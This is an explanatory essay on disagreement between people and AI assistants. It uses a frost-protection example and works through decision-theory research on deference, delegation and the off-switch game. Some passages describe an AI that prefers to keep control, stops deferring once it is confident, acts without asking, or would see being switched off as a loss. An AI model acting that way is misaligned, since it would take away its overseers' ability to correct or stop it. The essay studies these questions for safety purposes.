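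The economist Eric Van den Steen has studied companies where people openly disagree and have no private information that would settle the matter. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2001) gives the example of a software company in the early days of the internet. A product manager thinks the internet is a fad, while the chief executive thinks the product must be ready for it. Both will gain if the product succeeds.

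Suppose a grower and an employee both want to save a crop, and either sprinklers or a wind machine will work tonight, but not both. The grower is 80% sure the sprinklers will work, and the employee is 70% sure the wind machine will. Each knows what the other thinks.

The grower and the employee will each want to make the decision. The grower thinks the crop has an 80% chance of succeeding if the grower decides and 20% if the employee does. The employee thinks it has a 70% chance if the employee decides and 30% if the grower does. Either can value control without enjoying power or having a selfish aim. *The Limits of Authority* (Van den Steen, 2007) finds that letting employees follow their own beliefs makes them work harder when effort matters more on a well-chosen project, but makes coordination worse.

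Both will also welcome a test because each expects it to persuade the other, though one of them is likely to be disappointed. Suppose the test points to the right method 75% of the time. The grower thinks it will favour the sprinklers with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The employee thinks it will favour the wind machine with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60. The grower expects the employee's confidence in the sprinklers to rise from 30% to about 41% on average, and the employee expects the grower's confidence in the wind machine to rise from 20% to about 29%.

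Paying the employee for results can make the problem worse. In the model in Van den Steen (2008), in *Authority versus Persuasion*, an employee ignores an order when

α · γ · (2ν − 1) > c

Here ν is the employee's confidence in their own choice, α is how much the right choice adds to the chance of success, γ is the employee's reward for success, and c is the cost of disobeying. The employee's confidence in the ordered choice is 1 − ν, so 2ν − 1 is how much more confident they are in their own. If α is 0.5 and ν is 0.7, the left-hand side is a fifth of the reward. With a disobedience cost of 1, the employee obeys for a reward of 4 and disobeys for a reward of 10. A bonus for success therefore gives this employee more reason to use the wind machine, though it might make a lazy employee obey.

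Trying to persuade the employee can also backfire. With a reward of 4, the employee would have obeyed without the test. But if the test favours the wind machine, the employee's confidence in it rises to 87.5%. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 4 × 0.75 = 1.5, and the employee disobeys.

Some of this should apply to an AI. Any system that chooses actions by their expected results will rate its own choices above those of someone it disagrees with, so an assistant designed only to save the crop would have a reason to prefer being in charge. Training that gives a large reward for saved crops and only a small penalty for ignoring instructions might have the same effect as the bonus. A user may also choose an assistant that already shares their beliefs, just as employees in Van den Steen's 2001 model tend to join firms whose managers agree with them.

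Other assumptions fit AI assistants less well. An assistant has no wage, doesn't tire and can't resign, so the results about motivation don't apply to it directly, although they may apply to a grower who has to carry out its plan. A developer can retrain an assistant to have different beliefs or to value obedience for its own sake, which an employer can't do to an employee. In the models, beliefs change only in response to evidence, but current assistants' beliefs sometimes change without it.

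### When the parties divide the world differently

Suppose the assistant says there is a 25% chance of frost and the grower says 5%. The assistant may mean a temperature below zero at the weather station, while the grower means a night cold enough to kill buds. If one in five of the assistant's frosts kills buds, the two estimates are consistent. Two parties can also seem to agree because they give the same number, but mean different things by it.

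As before, the assistant can avoid this problem by forecasting the share of buds that will die. The problem is harder to avoid when the parties' whole pictures of the world differ. Oktar and colleagues return to Galileo's dispute with the Pope to show that shared evidence may not help in such cases. Astronomers could see that the stars stay the same size all year, and both sides took this as support for their view. Those who thought that the Earth was at the centre and the stars were fairly close took it as evidence that the Earth stays still, since the stars should look bigger when the Earth moves towards them. Those who thought the Earth moved also thought the stars were extremely far away, so they expected the Earth's orbit to be too small to make a visible difference.

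The two sides could have made more progress by asking how far away the stars were, because each side's reading of the evidence depended on its answer to that question. An assistant and a grower could likewise ask what each would expect to see if the other were right, and look for a case where their predictions differ.

Such differences in concepts are easy to miss. Oktar and colleagues cite a 2023 study of how people understand words for common animals and politicians. It estimated that even simple concepts have 10 to 30 versions in the population, although people wrongly assume that others share theirs. Asking each party which things are most alike can reveal these differences. A grower might group a windy freeze with a still frost because both kill buds, while an AI assistant might group it with other windy nights.

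Training an assistant to give the answers people prefer may hide differences in how it and they understand the world without removing them. Oktar and colleagues warn that a model could learn to agree with people on the surface while still representing the world very differently, and that its agreement would make the difference harder to detect.

### A policy that rewards better predictions

People who can't agree can still choose a rule for what to do. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider two or more people who share an AI agent and have different beliefs and goals. They look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs.

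If the agent is allowed to choose between policies by lottery, every such policy gives the highest possible value of

w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂. Here E₁[U₁] is how well the first person expects the policy to serve their goals. Suppose the agent will make an observation, o, and then take an action, a(o). The first person's expectation is a sum over everything the agent might observe:

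E₁[U₁] = Σ P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a(o)]

The second person's expectation has the same form. Substituting both into the weighted total gives

Σ ( w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a(o)] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a(o)] )

The agent can choose a different action for each observation, so it can maximise each term of this sum separately. After observing o, it should use the weights w₁ · P₁(o) and w₂ · P₂(o), rescaled to add up to 1, so whoever gave the observation a higher probability gains weight.

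For example, suppose both people start with a weight of 0.5, and the agent observes something that the first person gave a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.6. Multiplying each weight by the probability gives 0.1 and 0.3, and dividing these by their sum gives new weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If the same thing happens again, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9.

Critch and Russell use a cake to illustrate why people might accept this. Alice and Bob each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If their robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, and no robot that keeps fixed weights on their interests can give both of them an expected value of 27.

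### Applying the rule to a person and an AI

The example involves two humans, so applying the rule to a person and an AI extends it. The extension is simplest when the two have exactly the same goal, so that U₁ = U₂. The weights then act like probabilities that each party's world model is correct, and the rule becomes ordinary Bayesian updating between two forecasters.

Suppose the commercial grower and the assistant start with equal weights. The grower puts the chance of frost at 5% each night and the assistant puts it at 25%, so the combined chance is 15%. Protection is worth buying at 10%, so the policy is to buy it. Each frost-free night shifts weight to the grower, who gave that outcome a probability of 0.95, while the assistant gave it only 0.75. After five such nights in a row, the combined chance is about 9.7%, and the policy is to stop buying protection. If there had been a frost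 on the first night, the combined chance would have risen to about 22%.

The grower would think the policy wastes 5 on each of those first five nights, but would expect it to move towards 5% over time. The assistant would expect it to move towards 25%. They can therefore accept the same rule without settling in advance who is right or whether either should yield to the other.

However, the rule gives each party a single weight for all their beliefs. A grower who predicts rainfall badly would also have their beliefs about frost count for less, even if they understood frost perfectly. Keeping a separate track record for each subject would make more sense for a farm, but it would depart from the formula.

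The rule is much more worrying if the AI's goals differ from the person's. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, stresses that better predictions earn a party more weight for its goals as well as its beliefs. Being good at predicting frost doesn't justify replacing the grower's goals with the AI's, but an AI that predicted most things better than people could end up with nearly all the weight, even if it started with very little.

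Critch also points out that a Pareto-optimal policy can be very unfair, because it can serve one party and ignore the other. The parties may also have an incentive to lie about their beliefs or goals. The derivation assumes that they already know each other's beliefs and don't want to change their own. That assumption wouldn't hold if Bob had seen the cake being baked, since Alice should then ask him about it instead of betting against him.

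### The objection that these agreements are bets

Alice and Bob both prefer the all-or-nothing policy only because they disagree about the colour. Whatever the colour turns out to be, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while splitting the cake would have given them a total of 40. An onlooker who knew that they couldn't both be right might hesitate to call the all-or-nothing policy an improvement.

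The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people agree on a choice only because their differences in belief and in value cancel out. For example, the commercial grower and the hobby grower both buy protection at a price of 4, the commercial grower because the crop is valuable and the hobby grower because frost seems likely. If both learned that the true chance of frost was 5%, the hobby grower would stop buying it. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that protection is good for both of them.

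Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a stricter test for such agreements. Everyone must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and everyone must also prefer it under some single set of probabilities. The cake policy fails this test because Alice would prefer it to an even split only if the chance of red were above two-thirds, and Bob only if it were below one-third.

Critch replies that people who refuse such arrangements give up something they all want. When Alice and Bob choose the policy, each expects to gain, and neither knows who is wrong. If a shared system doesn't offer them such a policy, they may prefer to build separate systems, and Critch worries that countries doing so could end up in an arms race. This is a good reason to allow bets between people who understand the stakes, but it is less convincing when the loser could be left with almost no influence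 over a powerful system. Critch and Russell also acknowledge that the arrangement depends on people continuing to honour it after they have lost.

The objection does not apply if the parties have exactly the same goal. Suppose the grower and the assistant both prefer one policy to another. If both adopted the grower's probabilities, they would still both prefer it, because they value every outcome identically. So there is always a single set of probabilities under which both prefer the policy, and their agreement passes the test. But if the assistant cared even slightly less about the crop than the grower did, they could again agree on a policy for incompatible reasons.

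## Who should defer to whom

Suppose the grower and the assistant have talked for as long as they can and still disagree, perhaps because they started from different priors. The sprinklers have to be either on or off tonight, so one of them must defer to the other. They can't decide who should defer by asking who is right, because that is what they disagree about.

### When to let an AI decide

According to *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), you defer to an expert if you would rather use the expert's opinions than your own for every decision. Few people defer to anyone so completely. You may trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas, so the paper also describes "local" deference, which covers only certain questions.

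Assume for now that the person and the AI have the same goals. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply this idea to AI using a condition known as total trust:

E_person[ X | E_AI[X] ≥ t ] ≥ t

Dorst and colleagues proved that a person should be willing to delegate every decision to an AI exactly when one condition holds for every uncertain amount X, such as the profit from an orchard, and every number t. The condition is that if the person learns that the AI expects X to be at least t on average, the person then expects X to be at least t on average too.

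For one half of the proof, suppose the choice is between X and a sure payment of t. The AI takes X if it expects at least t from it, and otherwise takes the payment. So delegating differs from taking the payment only when the AI expects at least t from X. If the person thinks X averages less than t in those cases, they should make this decision themselves.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate total trust with two equally likely states, say frost and no frost. The person can bet on either, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. The AI doesn't know which state is the true one, but in both cases its forecast gives the true state a probability above one half.

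| What is coming | AI's chance of frost | AI's bet | What the AI expects to win | What it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 80% | Frost | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 |
| No frost | 10% | No frost | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1 |

A person who thinks the two states are equally likely expects to win 0 by choosing alone and 1 by delegating to the AI. The AI is also underconfident. It gives an 80% chance of frost only when frost is coming, so a person who knows this can be certain of frost when the AI says 80%.

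A forecaster can be informative and still be a bad one to delegate to. Dorst and colleagues describe an "anti-expert" that always gives the truth a probability of only 20%. A person who let it place their bets would lose every time, but if they knew about this fault, they could ask for its forecast and bet the other way.

### Trusting without copying

Total trust doesn't require a person to adopt the AI's probabilities. The forum post *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather forecaster who is better than you but overconfident when she says 75%, so your best estimate after hearing that is 70%. If you had to choose who decides before hearing her forecast, it would be better to choose her. But if you can hear the forecast first, you can do better still by correcting it.

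Suppose the assistant forecasts a 5% chance of frost on half of all nights and 25% on the other half. The 5% forecasts are accurate, but frost follows the 25% forecasts 30% of the time. A grower who knows only that frost comes on 17.5% of nights should let the assistant decide when to protect the crop, whatever protection costs. But if protection costs 28 and the crop is worth 100, the assistant will never buy it. A grower who hears "25%" and corrects it to 30% will buy protection on those nights and save an average of 2 on each.

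The grower can make this correction only with a record of forecasts and outcomes, which a few seasons of frost warnings might provide.

### When the AI may want something else

Delegating every decision to an AI is much harder to justify if its values may differ from the person's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that doing so is justified only if the person expects that learning exactly what the AI believes and values would lead them to agree with it on everything. If the person would then prefer one action to another, the AI must prefer it too. If the AI thinks one event is more likely than another, the person must come to think it at least as likely. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of possible decisions is wide.

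Therefore, if differences in beliefs and values cancel out in one decision, that isn't enough to justify deferring to an assistant in others. An assistant with the hobby grower's beliefs and values would buy frost protection in exactly the same cases as the commercial grower, so the commercial grower could safely let it run the sprinklers. But if money is worth the same to both of them in any weather, the assistant would take bets on frost that the commercial grower considers foolish.

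Delegating only some decisions requires much less agreement. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The person puts the chance of rain at 50%, and the AI will put it at either 60% or 40%. The person thinks the AI is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. Whatever the ticket costs, the person should let the AI decide whether to buy it. If the price is 0.9 and the AI puts the chance of rain at 60%, it will refuse the ticket, although the person would want to buy it if they knew the AI's estimate. But without that estimate the person would have refused it too, so delegating leaves them no worse off.

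A person may also accept some bad decisions from an AI that does better on average. In another of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob can look inside a different box first, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, both equally likely, so he sometimes opens it when Alice would be better off leaving it, and sometimes does the reverse. Letting him decide is then worth only about 1.92 to her. His information adds 0.33 and his different values take away 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

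An AI may also have opportunities that the person lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about everything, but Alice can bet on only three boxes, and her bets average 0.67. Bob can bet on two more, which raises his average to 1.9. If he bets for her, Alice could pay him 1 each time and still gain. But greater reach can just as easily make delegation worse if it gives the AI decisions in which a mistake does more harm.

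They suggest that people could learn by trial and error whether to delegate, but note that this works less well as the stakes rise. They also model both parties as having consistent probabilities and values, which they acknowledge is rarely true of people or AI systems.

### Weighing an AI's opinion

A person who has heard the AI's opinion still has to decide how much weight to give it. Some philosophers hold that you should replace your own reasons with the verdict of a recognised authority. Their main argument is that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will usually make you less accurate.

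Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that deferring to the point of setting aside one's own reasons is especially risky with AI. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has considered everything, even when it lacks information they have. If the system also influences what people read, its errors may be harder to notice. And if it gives a verdict without reasons, users who have set aside their own are left with none.

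Lange proposes a "total evidence" view instead, in which the AI's output is a reason to be weighed along with the user's others. By default, users should defer to an AI that has proved more reliable than they are in the relevant area. They should withhold or reconsider their deference in four circumstances:

- The question falls outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
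- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The user has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

A grower whose own thermometer regularly contradicts the weather station meets the last condition, but one who just hopes for a mild night doesn't. A grower relying on thirty years of experience with the same land falls somewhere in between, because experience can be good evidence even if the grower can't say what that evidence is.

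The track-record argument is right about someone who adjusts every forecast on a whim, but not about a grower who has learned that events the assistant forecasts at 25% happen 30% of the time. Lange's rule allows for this, but it doesn't quite match the idea behind it, because it requires users to defer outright unless one of the four conditions holds. Their own reasons therefore count for little in ordinary cases. The rule also relies on users to notice when something is wrong. Lange argues that this will help preserve their expertise, but someone who has accepted every forecast for ten years may no longer be able to do it.

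### Which adviser people choose

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people want an AI that disagrees with them, which is a separate question from whether they should listen to it. The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. The researchers built three AI advisers for each person. The table shows what each adviser might say to a parent who cares most about family.

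| Adviser | Advice | Reason | How often people chose to ask it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision and same values | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | 31% |
| Same decision, different values | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer | 29% |
| Different decision, same values | Take the promotion | The extra money is how you will care for them | 40% |

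People most often chose the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 8.3 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both their values and their decision (p = 0.006), and 10.1 points more often than the one that matched only their decision (p = 0.002).

The adviser that recommends the promotion shares the parent's goal but expects a different action to serve it, like the assistant that wants to run the sprinklers. The result is therefore encouraging for assistants that disagree with people about facts, but Park and colleagues varied the values that advisers appealed to, not their factual beliefs. They also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have chosen the dissenting adviser because they agreed with its advice.

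The preference disappeared when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates. Compared with the first part of the study, choices shifted by 12.9 points from the dissenting adviser to the one that matched on both, although no adviser was chosen reliably more often than the others. Participants could now also refuse all three, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

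The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% probably reflects reluctance to give up control. The change in which adviser people preferred is harder to interpret, because they could read the advice before choosing in the first part but had to guess what each adviser would do in the second. All the choices were hypothetical.

### The off-switch game

The same question arises in reverse when an AI has to choose whether to leave a decision to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

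The game assumes that the person knows whether the action is good. Under that assumption, a person who chooses sensibly will allow good actions and stop bad ones, so waiting is never worse for the robot than acting. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is better.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

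Now suppose the person judges rightly only with probability q. The person allows a good action with probability q, which contributes 0.6 × q × 10 = 6q. The person wrongly allows a bad one with probability 1 − q, which contributes −0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = −4 + 4q. Together these make

value of deferring = 10q − 4

| How often the person judges rightly | Acting | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 6 |
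| 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the more reliable judge should decide. If the robot estimates that acting is right 60% of the time, then by its own estimate deferring is better only if q, the probability that the human judges correctly, is above 0.6.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who may be better at recognising good actions than bad ones, or the reverse. This difference matters when the stakes are unequal. If the bad result were −30 and the person misjudged good and bad actions equally often, the robot would do better to switch itself off than to ask someone who was right less than two-thirds of the time. A person who blocked some good actions but never allowed a bad one would still be worth asking.

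Deferring to a person is sometimes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler couldn't tell whether anything had gone wrong. An assistant that wrongly thought a grower knew nothing about frost could reason the same way.

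In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use machine-learning models that learn a person's utility from their choices. They find that the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about that utility. The assistant in the frost example may not meet this condition, because it may be quite sure how much the grower values the crop. It can still be uncertain whether running the sprinklers would be good, since that depends on the weather. But then the grower's decision is useful to the assistant only if it thinks the grower knows something about the weather that it doesn't.

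### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted could still do something disastrous if it lacked a fact the person had. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case, in which the AI and the person have the same goal but see different things.

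In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is the old or new type. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each. Not running it has a value of 0.

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
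| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person does best to allow the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and refuse it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1. Version 2.0 comes up half the time, so this policy is worth 1 on average.

They can do better if the AI runs old code immediately and waits for the person's decision only when the code is new. The person still allows new code on version 2.0 and refuses it on version 1.0. The results in the four cases are 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. An AI with the same goal as a perfectly rational person therefore sometimes acts without giving that person a chance to stop it.

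If the AI could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The AI would get the same result if the person told it the version and let it decide. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the AI knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows.

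An AI does not necessarily defer more as the person learns more. A second version of the game has three equally likely operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to wait every time and for the person to allow the code only on version 2.0. This plan is worth 1. When the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A immediately and wait only with type B, which the person then allows on 1.1 and 2.0. This plan is worth 4/3, and the AI asks the better-informed person half as often.

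More communication can also make the AI wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the AI always waits, but almost never does if it can send one extra message. New information or messages can make a better plan possible, and that plan may require the AI to wait less.

In all these games, extra information and communication never make the best plan worse for the person, and the AI does better partly by waiting less. A developer who measured safety only by how often an AI asked permission would therefore misjudge some cases. But the games assume that both sides start from the same probabilities and understand the game the same way. An AI that misunderstands the situation might act without asking when it should have waited.

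### Relying on the estimate in dispute

In the example with +10 and −10, the AI compares its own estimate of the probability that its action is good with its own estimate of the probability that the person judges correctly. Suppose the person judges correctly 80% of the time, and the AI is 95% sure that its action is good when the evidence supports only 60%.

| | By the AI's estimate | In fact |
|---|---|---|
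| Acting | 9 | 2 |
| Deferring | 7.5 | 4 |

The AI expects to gain 1.5 by acting without the person, but loses 2 on average. It has made no reasoning mistakes, and its only goal is what is best for the person.

An AI that is wrong about the world may also misjudge how reliable a person is. An assistant that expects frost too often will conclude that a grower who leaves the frost sprinklers off has poor judgement. Asking it to defer whenever the grower is the better judge won't help, because it will use the same faulty world model to decide who the better judge is.

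If an AI and a person disagree because their world models differ, neither model can be used to settle which is better. This is the main argument for deference that doesn't depend on the AI's own estimate of who is right. An AI that has to defer even when it is confident will also defer when its confidence is misplaced. OpenAI's rule that a model must not treat its prediction of what a user would decide as the user's decision works this way, because it applies even when the model is sure of the prediction.

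The grower's world model is in dispute too, so the argument needs further reasons to favour the grower. One is that a person who keeps control can hand it over later, once there is evidence that the AI is reliable, whereas an AI that has control and is wrong about its own reliability may see no reason to hand control back. Another is that the same AI may advise thousands of growers and make the same mistake for all of them, while growers deciding for themselves are more likely to make different mistakes.

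### Learning until there is no reason to defer

One response is to design an AI that stays uncertain about what people want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, objected that the uncertainty would not last, and called this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection as a reply to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed the off-switch game.

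An uncertain AI defers because it can learn from the person's decision. But it could also learn by watching and questioning people, and then act on what it had learned. The more it learns this way, the less it can learn from their decisions. In the example with +10 and −10, asking a person who is always right is worth 10 × (1 − p) more than acting, where p is the AI's probability that the action is good. That difference is 4 when p is 0.6, 0.5 when p is 0.95 and only 0.01 when p is 0.999. At 0.999, even a tiny drawback to asking would outweigh the benefit. If the AI thinks the person makes mistakes, it will stop deferring sooner.

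This would be harmless if the AI had learned the truth, but it is a problem if the AI could never have reached the truth from its initial beliefs. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and isn't sure which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but not to listen when they say they don't want paperclips, because that isn't true under any of the possibilities it considers.

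An AI might also have less reason to defer now if it could predict how its uncertainty would be resolved. It could foresee that people would want to stop it before it had finished learning, and that being stopped would be a loss by its own standards.

The argument applies equally to beliefs about facts. Suppose an assistant has asked a grower for every reason to expect a mild night and has taken them all into account. The assistant then learns nothing new when the grower refuses to run the sprinklers, because it had already predicted the refusal. If it weighed those reasons badly, hearing the grower object again won't correct the mistake.

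To avoid this, an AI would have to believe that its best estimate, even after considering all the evidence, might be worse than the person's in a way it couldn't correct for. This is hard to express as ordinary uncertainty, because an AI that knew how its estimate was wrong would change it.

Ryan Carey's 2018 work supports a similar conclusion. Garber and colleagues cite it for dropping the assumption that the AI and the person have exactly the same payoffs. If a programming error gives the AI a wrong account of what people value, the AI may no longer be able to infer what the designers intended from an order to shut down, and it can lose its incentive to obey.

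### A robot that nobody can correct

An AI can also become impossible to correct while it is still uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The person must place the next block at the side to build the first shape, but could equally well place it at the side or on top to build the second.

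Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.3. The person places a block at the side. The robot assumes that the person is simply building, so it expects someone who wanted the first shape to do this every time and someone who wanted the second to do it half the time. It compares 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the first shape with 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the second. The probability of the first shape rises only to 0.3/0.65 ≈ 0.46, so the robot builds the second. Placing the block on top would have made the second shape seem even more likely. If the robot starts with a probability below one-third for the first shape, no placement of that block can prevent the mistake.

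Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects people to choose their actions partly to inform it. A person who wanted the second shape could have made this clear by placing the block on top. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a sign that they want the first. The program works this out in stages:

1. It predicts what a person would do if they were building alone.
2. It works out how a simple robot would interpret each of those actions.
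3. It predicts which action a person would choose in order to guide that simple robot.
4. It interprets the person's real action in the light of that prediction.

They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible cooperation in a class of tasks where each goal can be matched with an action that identifies it. The robot then responds to the person regardless of what it believed at the start.

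The proposal has the robot give more weight to people's actions as evidence of their goals, which is useful when its first guess is wrong. But the robot still has to infer what the person means, and the person's real goal has to be among those it considers. Some researchers also worry that such a robot will misread people who aren't trying to inform it. And the method is for a robot that is wrong about the goal, so a clearer signal of the goal wouldn't help an assistant that already knows the grower wants to save the crop but is wrong about the weather.

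### The cost of overruling an AI that is right

Deference leads to worse results when the AI is right. If the true chance of frost is 25% and the assistant obeys a commercial grower who thinks it is 5%, the grower loses an average of 15 on every such night. In the deletion game, requiring the AI to wait every time would reduce the average result from 7/4 to 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar drawback to making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The robot defers more, but it also becomes worse at choosing what to propose, and it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. Since an overconfident robot is hard to correct, they conclude that a robot should represent its uncertainty accurately rather than err in either direction.

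Whether the AI does better by always deferring depends on how often its confidence is justified. In the earlier example, the AI is 95% sure of its action and the person judges rightly 80% of the time. Deferring loses 1.5 on average if the AI's confidence is justified, but gains 2 if the evidence supports only 60% confidence. Always deferring is therefore better than acting if the AI's confidence is justified in fewer than 57% of cases, and worse above that.

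That calculation treats every mistake as equally easy to recover from. Suppose acting on unjustified confidence loses another 10 on average because nobody can undo the result. Deferring then gains 12 when the AI's confidence is unjustified, so it is better unless that confidence is justified in more than 89% of cases.

The AI can't base this percentage on its own confidence, because the percentage is meant to check that confidence. It has to come from a record of outcomes that people can examine, and the record may justify trusting the AI with some decisions but not others. If frost has followed about a quarter of the assistant's 25% forecasts for several seasons, the grower could let it run the sprinklers whenever its forecast is above 10%, and withdraw that permission after a bad season. The grower would still have no such record to rely on if the assistant recommended replanting the orchard.
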